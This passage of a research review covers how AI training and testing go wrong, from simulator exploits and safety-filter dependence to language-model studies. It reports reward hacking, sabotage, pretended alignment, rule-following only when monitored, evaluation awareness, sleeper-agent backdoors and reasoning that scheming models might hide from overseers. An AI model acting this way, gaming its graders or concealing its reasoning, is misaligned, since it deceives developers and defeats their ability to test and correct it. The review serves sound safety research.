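*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) measures the sim-to-real gap by subtracting the real score from the simulated one. By that measure, the gap here is about 11.6. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a 1160% loss because they measure it against human performance. The agent lost about 99.8% of its simulated score. A small gap isn't necessarily good, since an agent that plays at random in both settings has no gap.

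The camera alone reduced the simulation-trained agent to almost random play, even while the game paused. The picture was somewhat blurred, dim and distorted, but a person could still have played from it. Because the agent was already playing so badly with the pauses, the experiment can't show how much damage removing them would have done by itself. The scores of 0.65 and 0.49 suggest that learning was harder without the pauses, but each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

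Agents trained with a camera weren't robust either. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera image up by five pixels, the scores of both camera-trained agents fell to about 0.02, so it is hard to attribute the whole collapse to simulation. This form of deep Q-learning learned to play from one particular view, and the simulation's view differed from the camera's.

The training times work out at about 390 steps per second in simulation, 14 with the camera and 6 in the full real version. Developers who found a fault could retrain the simulated agent overnight, but retraining in the full real version would take nearly three weeks.

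The game's frame rate doesn't explain all of this, because 10 million frames at 60 per second take only about two days. The camera, the key presses and the learning calculations also took time. The keyboard device could press and release a key almost instantly, but Zhou and colleagues deliberately made each press last 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. They could have shortened the presses, but the set-up would then have been less like human play. Developers couldn't choose to shorten the delay from a heavy robot arm or a person who takes an hour to reply. Zhou and colleagues suggest running several real set-ups in parallel to collect experience faster, though this adds no serial time.

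### Reality differs from itself too

A smaller version of the sim-to-real gap exists between robots of the same design. Javed and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games for six hours each, then moved them to a second robot of identical design. The agents did worse in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. Testing one robot therefore gives imperfect evidence about others built to the same design.

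In the two games where Javed and colleagues let the agents keep learning on the second robot, the agents' play improved. Continued learning is a sensible fix, but the system in use is then no longer the one that passed the test.

Some robots don't need accelerated training. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Open Ant* that a small walking robot could learn to walk from scratch with either of two different algorithms in about an hour of real experience, which is short enough for a developer to watch in full. They also trained walking programs in simulation and transferred them successfully to the robot, so agents trained in simulation don't always collapse as they did in Breakout.

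Researchers disagree about how realistic a training simulator needs to be. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Across five tasks, more photorealistic training images consistently improved the success rate on real robots. More realistic physics also helped, but less, even when compared with extreme distortions of gravity, friction and bounciness. This suggests a drawback to skipping rendering for speed, as the makers of the fast driving simulators did.

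In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025), by contrast, less realism sometimes improved the performance of physical robots. Teams of robots trained for a ball task in a deliberately simple simulator. In one scenario, the full training recipe scored 0.90, but giving the simulated robots their realistic size reduced the score to 0.20. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues argue more generally that faithful simulation of a humanoid robot can hinder learning. They also warn that measurements used to tune one simulator may not carry over to another, which makes switching simulators harder.

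These results are compatible if training and testing need different simulators. A simplified simulator can be a good place for an agent to learn but a poor place to test whether it can handle conditions the simulator leaves out. Developers can train quickly in a crude simulator, test in a slower and more accurate one, and then try the result on hardware. They may have to repeat this cycle, as happened with the fusion controller. Li and colleagues report that its developers discovered an unstable, hard-to-model region of plasma behaviour only by repeatedly training the controller and trying it on the real machine. They then changed the reward so that the controller would avoid that region.

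### Free energy and flying grasshoppers

Learning algorithms can also exploit a simulator's errors, because they favor whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), the classic collection of cases, contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures. To breed them, the computer makes many random variants, keeps those with the highest scores and varies them again.

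In the 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims bred creatures to swim in a simulator that used the Euler method. Some twitched small body parts very fast. This created energy, much as it did with the fast spring above, and shot them through the water. Others exploited a bug in the collision code by knocking two corners of their own bodies together, which launched them into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later bred soft robots in a simulator that was meant to save computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a handful of cells, which gave them the longest time steps. Their undersides then sank into the floor between steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and they drifted along by vibrating. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, add damping and change how the simulator chose its time step.

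Unusual learning speed was a useful warning sign in two other cases. Robert Feldt evolved control software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In the other case, a simulated robot arm took five times as long as usual to learn to reach a target. A bug had disabled its main motor, and the arm was turning itself by whipping its elbow. Someone looking only at the final score could have missed both problems.

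Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the problem of evaluation awareness. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because he had used the same inputs in every test and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Randomising the inputs helped, but some organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time, so some of them passed the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors had there.

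These stories show that such exploits happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because researchers contributed them for being surprising and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Acceleration probably makes exploits more common, since a search that tries more variants has more chances to hit a rare bug. Such a search can also find bugs that people miss. One algorithm exploited an unknown fault in the Atari game *Q\*bert* and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the fault.

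### Slowing the agent down

An informal experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II slowed the agent down. It came from a proposal to run a very capable AI system on slow hardware, or a "slow substrate". The system would reason just as well, but people or weaker AI systems would have more time to supervise each decision. The proposer compared this to slowing Einstein's brain so that he needed 40 years instead of 10 to produce the theory of relativity.

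He hoped that running a superintelligent system on slow hardware would let weaker supervisors keep up well enough to correct it. He did not claim that slow hardware would contain the system, which might still work out how to escape to faster machines. He also accepted that supervision might fail if the gap in ability were too large, just as a chimpanzee given a million years might never understand relativity.

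StarCraft II is a reasonable game for studying speed because both sides gather resources, build bases and fight at the same time. The experimenter used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with a version of the game that describes the situation in text, and the model replied with a list of orders. In earlier research, the model had won 11 of 20 games against the built-in Level 5 opponent, but the game had paused while the model generated its reply. When the experimenter let the game keep running, the model won no games.

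He then switched to Level 1, the easiest opponent, and added artificial delays to the model's usual response time of about 6.2 seconds. He played ten games at each setting:

| Added delay | Total response time | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

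Ten games are too few to measure any of these win rates precisely. Even ten wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate as low as 74%. But chance is a very poor explanation for the fall from ten wins to none. The model may have coped with the shorter delays because the game kept carrying out the model's queued orders while the model prepared its next reply.

One of the experimenter's logs casts doubt on his report that the model reasoned well throughout and was only too slow to react. Almost 14 minutes into a game, with over 12,000 minerals unspent and an army of only worker units, the model wrote that it was still in the early game. Slow replies would explain some of the unspent minerals, but not why the model misjudged the stage of the game.

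The experiment shows that delay makes an agent weaker at a task with deadlines, but not that it makes the agent easier to supervise, which matters more to the proposal. The opponent was trying to beat the model, not check its decisions, and nobody measured whether a slower model was easier to correct.

A critic also objected that the model had no practice at playing slowly, so it played badly in ways that a better-prepared slow player could avoid. Such a player might build automatic defences, concentrate on its economy and avoid battles that need constant attention. Testers who slow down a system trained at normal speed could therefore conclude that slow systems are weaker, and so safer, than they are. The critic suggested training agents from scratch at many different speeds, in a game simple enough to make this practical, such as a continuous version of Pong.

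The experimenter replied that models able to reason at length might notice that they were too slow and change strategy without any training. If he is right, the critic's worry becomes more serious, because a test on GPT-3.5 would be an even weaker guide to how such a model behaves. Caution is also needed when a model is sped up. With the same weights, GPT-3.5 went from winning no games against the Level 5 opponent to winning about half when the game waited for it. Moving a tested model to faster hardware may likewise make it more capable at urgent tasks, so the developer would need to repeat the tests that involve deadlines.

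### Checking a learner while it learns

Developers can attach a program that monitors a learner during training instead of slowing the learner down. In *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023) designed monitors to determine whether the agent has seen enough of its environment, how far its behaviour is from the best possible, and how many more steps it needs to evaluate a new way of acting.

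The monitor records every action, its outcome and the reward. From these records it estimates the value of each situation, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from there. It also estimates how uncertain that value is. To judge the agent's behaviour, it divides the value of what the agent currently does by the estimated value of the best alternative. A ratio near 1 means there is little left to gain. The monitor only observes, so it doesn't change what the agent learns.

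Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho illustrated this with a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to one of three areas in each of six hourly shifts a night. They considered the environment sufficiently learned once the estimated bias in every value was below 5% and the standard deviation below 2%. They also asked how long the agent would need to re-evaluate a fixed patrol schedule if crime patterns changed. The monitor predicted at most 62 shifts, and a simulated run took about 30. In real time, 62 shifts would take just over ten nights, while a simulator could run them almost instantly.

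This comes closer to verification than ordinary testing does, because the requirement is explicit and the monitor reports when the evidence meets it. But the example has only 18 situations and three actions. The method requires the agent to try every action in every situation, which is impossible for a robot with a camera or a model that reads text. A good result also means that the agent has learned to collect reward, whether or not the reward describes what people want.

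Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho left deep networks to future work. Developers have used less exact methods for larger systems. For example, the household-robot project tested checkpoints automatically, but only on chosen tasks.

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that would lead somewhere unsafe. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test whether learning with such a filter leaves them dependent on it. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For docking, the filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the craft approached its target.

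Hamilton and colleagues repeated each set-up with ten random starting points, then tested every finished agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. They found that agents sometimes came to depend on the filter. With one common algorithm and one type of filter, pendulum agents succeeded every time in both conditions. In two-dimensional docking, the success rate was 92% with the filter but only 34% without. Penalising agents whenever the filter had to intervene narrowed the difference to 73% with the filter and 46% without. In three-dimensional docking with the penalty, the agents did about equally well in both conditions. Some agents became dependent while others trained in the same way did not, so testing one agent is not enough to show that a training method avoids dependence.

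The most reliable approach overall was to train without a filter and penalise the agents for breaking the safety limits. Simulators have an advantage here because an agent can crash thousands of times without damaging hardware and learn from the crashes. On hardware, developers may need the filter during training. If they plan to remove it afterwards, they should then test without it, since a perfect record with the filter on could be mostly due to the filter.

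Another option is to leave the protection on permanently. Javed and colleagues gave their joystick robots a reflex that stops a motor and briefly cuts its power when the current gets too high. The robots ran for weeks without mechanical failure. It hardly matters if an agent comes to rely on a protection like this, as long as the protection keeps working.

### From robots to language models

Language-model agents often work with code, files and web pages, which testers can reproduce much more faithfully than they can simulate a foot hitting the ground. A copy of a company's software can behave almost exactly like the original, with no time-step errors. But the software's users and overnight jobs still take as long as usual.

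Exploits can be worse in software than in simulated robots because they may work outside the test. A robot that moves by sinking through a simulated floor fails on a real one. Lehman and colleagues also describe a system for repairing programs. It produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave that program full marks. The same program can delete files on any computer where it has permission.

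The simulator studies give good reasons to test language-model agents both with and without safety filters, to keep the environment running while the agent thinks, and to change the inputs slightly between trials. But their numerical results don't apply to these agents. An agent that learned Breakout from a single camera view had seen almost nothing else, whereas a language model has already read about a vast range of situations, so it might cope much better with a small change in its surroundings.

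The same reading that makes today's models unsuitable for a simbox also makes Ofria's first repair less likely to be enough. His organisms responded to particular numbers, so randomising the numbers removed the cue. But a language model could recognise a safety test from its general form even if every detail were new. Finding out how often this happens, and when in training it begins, requires experiments on language models.

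## Studies of how behaviour changes during training

Developers test a language model at a few points during training. If the run is fast, an unwanted habit can appear after one test and be well established before the next. It can also appear and then stop showing in the model's behaviour, leaving the model changed in a way that the next test doesn't detect. To find out whether this happens, researchers save many checkpoints from one run and test each of them.

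### Sudden changes

Many of these studies concern emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) using insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied when emergent misalignment appears during training. They reproduced it by training only a tiny add-on to the model, which was simple enough to follow from step to step. The add-on changed abruptly during a short stretch of training, and there was a matching abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

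Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the same effect in 12 open models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the insecure code from any damage that fine-tuning does in general.

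In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. In the larger of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, the secure and insecure versions scored about the same for the first eight of roughly 40 updates, and then the insecure version's score fell sharply. It finished 3.1 points below the secure version in one run and 4.4 points below in the other. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they still looked aligned.

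Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping early. This is good advice if developers test often enough to know when to stop, but the timing of the change was hard to predict. The other affected model, Qwen3-235B, still looked clean at step 24 in one run but only until step 12 in another, although the runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. A test schedule that worked for one run could have missed the change in the other.

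A clean result meant only that the test found no statistically significant difference. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour. The change in behaviour had probably begun before the ordinary test could detect it.

The researchers in these experiments used insecure code deliberately. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that was closer to normal practice. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing some reward hacks, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in its own reinforcement learning. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of misalignment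 rose sharply. It also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims. Ordinary chat-based safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its rewards during training, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. When the training prompts presented the hacks as acceptable, models hacked but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked.

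This gives developers a useful warning. Reward hacking happens inside the training episodes, where software can look for it continuously, so developers can run extra tests when it rises sharply instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. The warning depends on the software recognising the hack, and it would not reveal misalignment with another cause.

### Gradual changes

Other behaviours grow slowly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model does what people want or what it thinks will earn reward from the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work. The two motives usually produce the same behaviour because graders mostly reward what people want.

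To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning copies of it on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. They ran the experiment on an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

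| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Two checkpoints are too few to show whether the change was smooth. Højmark and colleagues also tested several checkpoints on choices of coding style, where the preference for the grader's side, averaged over 14 evaluations, trended upward through the run. This average could hide sudden jumps, because 14 evaluations that each jumped at a different time would average out to a roughly steady rise. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others.

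The visible signs changed far less. On tests designed to bring the behaviour out, 30% to 32% of the o3 checkpoints' transcripts contained open reasoning about the grader, and 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at it. A developer tracking only these signs would have concluded that little had changed, even though the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what seemed likely to be rewarded.

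*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a similar drift in a much simpler setting, where a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model exploited loopholes more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. This comparison shows that training changed the behaviour, but not when during training the change happened.

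Developers who compare each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss gradual change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of 300 test cases, and the rate rises by two percentage points from each test to the next. Chance alone often produces a difference of three points between two tests of that size, so a two-point rise would not stand out. After ten such rises, the rate is 40%. Comparing each checkpoint with the first one as well would reveal the drift much sooner.

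### A behaviour that peaked early

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, found a behaviour that grew and then partly disappeared in some runs. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. They gave it no examples of behaving differently when unobserved.

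They then ran reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule made the model less helpful. In the first, the model was a sales agent that had to recommend the expensive plan, although the free plan always suited the customer. In the second, it had to skip code checks for users who didn't pay, and in the third, it had to pass questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model. The reward favoured following the rule, and every training episode contained a file indicating that the session was monitored.

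Mitrani Hadida and colleagues measured how much more often the model followed the rule when monitored than when unmonitored. The figures after training are averages over four runs.

| Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip code checks for non-paying users | 1 point | 61 points |
| Pass sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

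The reward could not prevent the model from learning to follow the rule only when watched, because if someone is always watching, such a model gets the same score as one that always follows the rule. A test in an obviously monitored setting could not have distinguished them either, and would simply have shown the model getting better at following the rule.

Each run lasted only 20 steps, with an evaluation every two. In some runs with the code checks and the sensitive questions, the gap peaked early and then shrank. A developer who tested those runs only at step 20 would have found a smaller gap than one who tested halfway. The model may have been learning to follow the rule everywhere, so the shrinking gap isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. The runs were too short to tell whether the gap would have closed.

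The result also depends on the traits the researchers instilled. In two of the three settings, a version of the model without those traits showed no such gap after the same reinforcement learning. In the third, it showed a partial gap that came from following the policy. The trained habit carried over between the three settings, but not to an independent test in which the model had to report a recommendation to shut itself down. Misreporting on that test fell slightly after reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary-looking rewards can enlarge a small tendency to behave differently when watched, but not that they usually create one.

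The shorter a temporary behaviour lasts, the more likely testers are to miss it. If it is visible for one day and they test once a week, they have a one-in-seven chance of seeing it. If the same run goes five times faster, the behaviour is visible for less than five hours and the chance falls to one in 35. Scheduling tests by training step instead of by calendar keeps the chance at one in seven. Saving checkpoints is better still, because testers can return to them after the run has finished, provided someone is willing to commit the storage and time.

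### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. The run was aimed only at capability and did not train the model to look for tests.

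Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI, where Nitishinskaya works, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about scoring and supervision over the course of some capability training. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning "metagaming" and see current models as a chance to study it directly.

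A critical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes how much these findings show. It cites the researchers' own statements that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same stretch of training, and that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. One of the transcripts it examines comes from a benchmark that asks models about their own situation, where some thought about being tested is hard to avoid. The objection is fair with regard to harm, but it matters less to a tester, because a model can spoil a test by recognising it even if it never cheats.

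Outsiders can check how behaviour changes during training by using the open OLMo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from every stage. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, compared two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. References to being tested appeared roughly twice as often in the version with more training. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, built on this by following the behaviour through every stage of training. Such references were negligible during pre-training, rose substantially with the first fine-tuning, fell when the model was trained on preferred answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. The cbai-eval-awareness project has released checkpoints from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of an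 OLMo fine-tuning run, so researchers can trace how the rise begins.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested two sizes of OLMo 3 on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, taking three answers to each. A second model judged whether each answer showed any sign that the first model thought it was being tested.

| Stage of training | Smaller model (7 billion weights) | Larger model (32 billion weights) |
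|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of the increase consists of answers that the judge called weak or ambiguous. Explicit statements stayed below 0.6% throughout and were most common after pre-training alone. The measured level also depends heavily on the scoring scale. When Heidari and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 3, the judge found some sign of awareness in 57% to 67% of answers from the later stages, compared with 9% and 15% after pre-training. Both scales show a clear rise at the first fine-tuning stage, so the timing of the rise is more reliable than any single percentage.

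Heidari and colleagues also measured the internal activity of the six models they studied. In all six, a simple formula applied to that activity could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance, but its score for a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model's output would mention being tested. The formula may partly detect the format of benchmark questions, since a school maths problem looks unlike most chats. Still, a model's internal activity may reflect that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it.

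Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 20.6% from the o3 study because the models, tests and methods differ.

A model's awareness of being tested matters to testers only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stated awareness had little effect on open models' behaviour, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. They also cite the 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which reasoning about being tested made the model less likely to act covertly.

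If awareness does improve behaviour, a test can show progress where there is none. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does:

measured rate = share aware × 1% + share unaware × 10%

When the model suspects a test in 2% of cases, the measured misbehaviour rate is 9.8%. The rate falls to 8.1% when the model suspects a test in 20.6% of cases, and to 2.8% at 80%. Developers therefore see misbehaviour drop by more than two-thirds, even though the model is just as likely as before to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

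Test awareness most affects the results of a single test at the end of training, because it has often risen by then. An earlier checkpoint is less likely to recognise the test, so its results are easier to trust, but it is not the model that people will use. Developers therefore need results from both the earlier checkpoint and the final model. If the measured fault rate falls while test awareness rises, they have reason to doubt the fall.

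### Can late training repair an early error?

Research on critical learning periods suggests that more training can't always remove a fault, which makes finding one late more serious. The term comes from biology, where an animal that can't see properly early in life may never develop normal vision, even if its eyes later recover.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to classify small photographs, which they blurred at the start of training. They then switched to sharp photographs and trained for another 160 passes through the data. If they removed the blur within about the first 40 passes, the network largely recovered. If the blur lasted 140 passes, the final error rate was over 18%, compared with about 6% for a network that never saw blurred images. Turning the photographs upside down at the start did no lasting harm, so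 the effect depends on the kind of alteration as well as how long it lasts.

Later work found that some corrections only help if they come early. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. When they applied the techniques only after an initial period, the final network was no better than if they had never used them. When they stopped after that period, the network did about as well as with continuous use. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) then showed that critical periods occur even in networks simple enough to analyse exactly, and that these periods depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

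None of these experiments studied how language models behave, and a blurred photograph is only loosely comparable to a bad motive. The closest evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted it deliberately, which may have made it unusually durable.

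Heidari and colleagues found that the internal direction separating tests from conversations in OLMo 3 changed considerably during the first fine-tuning stage, then stayed almost identical through the later ones. This fits the idea that early post-training fixes some features in place, but the direction may have stayed the same simply because nothing in the later stages acted to change it.

Later training can remove other early errors. The traits that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues instilled had the side effect of raising the share of forbidden requests that the model obeyed from 0.3% to 5.5%. Reinforcement learning reversed this increase, although it wasn't meant to.

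Developers therefore can't know in advance whether a late fix will work. The safer repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the error and train again without its cause. Acceleration makes this easier. Brown and colleagues couldn't afford to retrain GPT-3 when they found their filtering bug, but a run that takes a day is easy to repeat. However, acceleration also means that a sensitive early stage may be over within hours, so developers must save checkpoints from it before they know they will need them.

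### Assessing the whole training run

In 2026, a researcher at Apollo Research proposed that outside organisations should examine training runs as well as finished models. The main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers.

A fully trained model that schemes escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers can't follow its reasoning. The researcher argues that both conditions are less likely to hold partway through training. A model that has just discovered scheming probably has to write out its reasoning, because the reasoning isn't yet automatic. It also has to learn what its developers can see, and until it does, it will sometimes misbehave at the wrong moment and get caught.

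Further training could then remove this evidence without removing the scheming:

- Each time the model is caught, training penalises it, which may teach it to be more careful about when to misbehave.
- Developers often penalise long reasoning, so thoughts that the model uses regularly may disappear from the text.
- Training a model to give pleasant answers can also make its written reasoning sound more innocent.
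- Developers who find alarming reasoning may train the model on nicer-looking examples.

The researcher suggests that GPT-5.6 may be a case of reasoning becoming automatic. On Apollo's tests for covert behaviour, it was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested, perhaps because recognising the tests had become too easy to need any thought. It could also have been less aware that it was being tested, and the mentions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

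The argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet observed scheming develop on its own. The researcher is "very uncertain", but gives a somewhat greater than 50% chance that scheming would be visible during training and much harder to see at the end. The checkpoint experiments partly support this. In the o3 run, the visible signs of reward-seeking stayed roughly level while the behaviour grew. But in the experiment with Kimi K2.6, reasoning about monitoring became more explicit. Before reinforcement learning, it explained between 2% and 26% of the cases in which the monitored model followed the rule, and afterwards more than 90%. Twenty training steps may be too few for such reasoning to fade.

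An assessment could involve three kinds of access. In checkpoint tests, assessors test intermediate versions of the model, either directly or by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run. Direct testing is better because assessors can follow up anything odd. In data inspections, they examine the training examples, scoring rules and recorded episodes. These can show whether training rewarded deceptive behaviour, while checkpoint tests show only that the model behaves deceptively in tests. In process reviews, assessors examine a log of what the developer noticed during the run and what it changed in response.

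Developers already do some of this. Anthropic, for example, reviews transcripts from training. The researcher argues for outside assessors mainly because of developers' incentives. A developer has a commercial reason to fix cheating that spoils a model's work, but much less reason to search for a problem that doesn't show in the product. It also can't prove to the public that a run was free of problems without revealing secrets, whereas an outside assessor could inspect the secrets and publish only the conclusion.

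Secrecy is also the biggest obstacle. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so assessors could work on the developer's computers with strict limits on what they copy out. An algorithm is harder to protect because an assessor who understands it can't forget it, and the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement. The other obstacle is that no established method exists. Assessors need access to develop one, but developers have little reason to give it to people who don't yet have a method.

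The researcher suggests starting with limited sharing. A developer could share an old run whose secrets have lost their value, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. It could also run the assessors' screening prompts on its own data and return just the scores. Sharing the data between neighbouring checkpoints seems especially promising, because a sudden change in behaviour narrows the search to a small amount of data. It would help much less with a slow drift like the one in o3, where the cause may be spread over the whole run.

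Unlike tests of the finished model, these assessments can run alongside training, so the researcher doesn't expect them to delay releases. This is reasonable for the assessments themselves, but if the assessors find something serious, the developer has to stop, go back or accept the risk, and stopping or going back takes time. The claim is also weaker when training is fast. If a run lasts four days and a careful investigation takes two weeks, the findings will come too late for anyone to intervene in the run, though they can still influence the release.

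### When repairs train a model to pass

When a test reveals a fault, developers change the training and test again. Each change may be sensible, but the researcher at Apollo warns that many rounds of this in effect optimise the model to pass the tests. If developers keep adding nicer-looking reasoning until no alarming reasoning remains, the result may differ little from directly training the model to hide such reasoning.

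Repairing a model until it passes a test can hide faults as well as remove them. Suppose a test reveals 100 faults during a project. Each attempted repair removes the fault 80% of the time, does nothing 10% of the time, and hides the fault from the test 10% of the time. The developers keep going until the test finds nothing. By then they have removed about 89 faults and hidden about 11, but the test result is the same as it would be for a model that never had a fault.

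Those percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If repairs almost never hide a fault, repeated testing and fixing is good engineering. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect that some repairs will hide faults. Correcting a model that follows its grader may teach it only what the grader rewards in that setting, without changing why it behaves well.

In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, special training cut the rate of covert actions in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but it also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. Recognising a test itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

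Choosing among checkpoints by their test results can make a system look better than it is, even if the developers make no repairs. Suppose 20 checkpoints all misbehave in 5% of cases, and the developers test each on 300 cases and release the one with the lowest measured rate. That rate will typically be under 3% by luck alone. Testing the released checkpoint on 300 new cases would give an estimate of about 5%.

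Faster training makes both problems worse, because a team that can retrain overnight can fit far more repairs and more candidate checkpoints into a month. The team can limit the damage by keeping some tests out of the repair process and running them rarely. Once one of these tests leads to a repair, it is no longer independent, and the team needs a new one, ideally in a different style.

The type of repair matters too. If a faulty scoring rule taught a model to cheat, developers can fix the rule and restart from a checkpoint before the cheating began, or they can train over the cheating with examples of good behaviour. Restarting removes the cause, whereas training over the cheating mainly changes the behaviour that tests can detect. Because the two finished models might get identical scores, developers would record each repair and what prompted it under the proposal for process reviews.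 Nobody has yet worked out how many times developers can train over bad behaviour before it becomes a problem.

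## Methods that speed up the tests

If learning can run faster than real time, testers can try to speed up their tests too. Engineers have sped up hardware tests for decades, and developers of driverless cars and language models have their own methods. Some methods need fewer trials and others need less computing or human attention, but a method that reduces one of these can take more wall-clock time.

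### Ageing a chip in an oven

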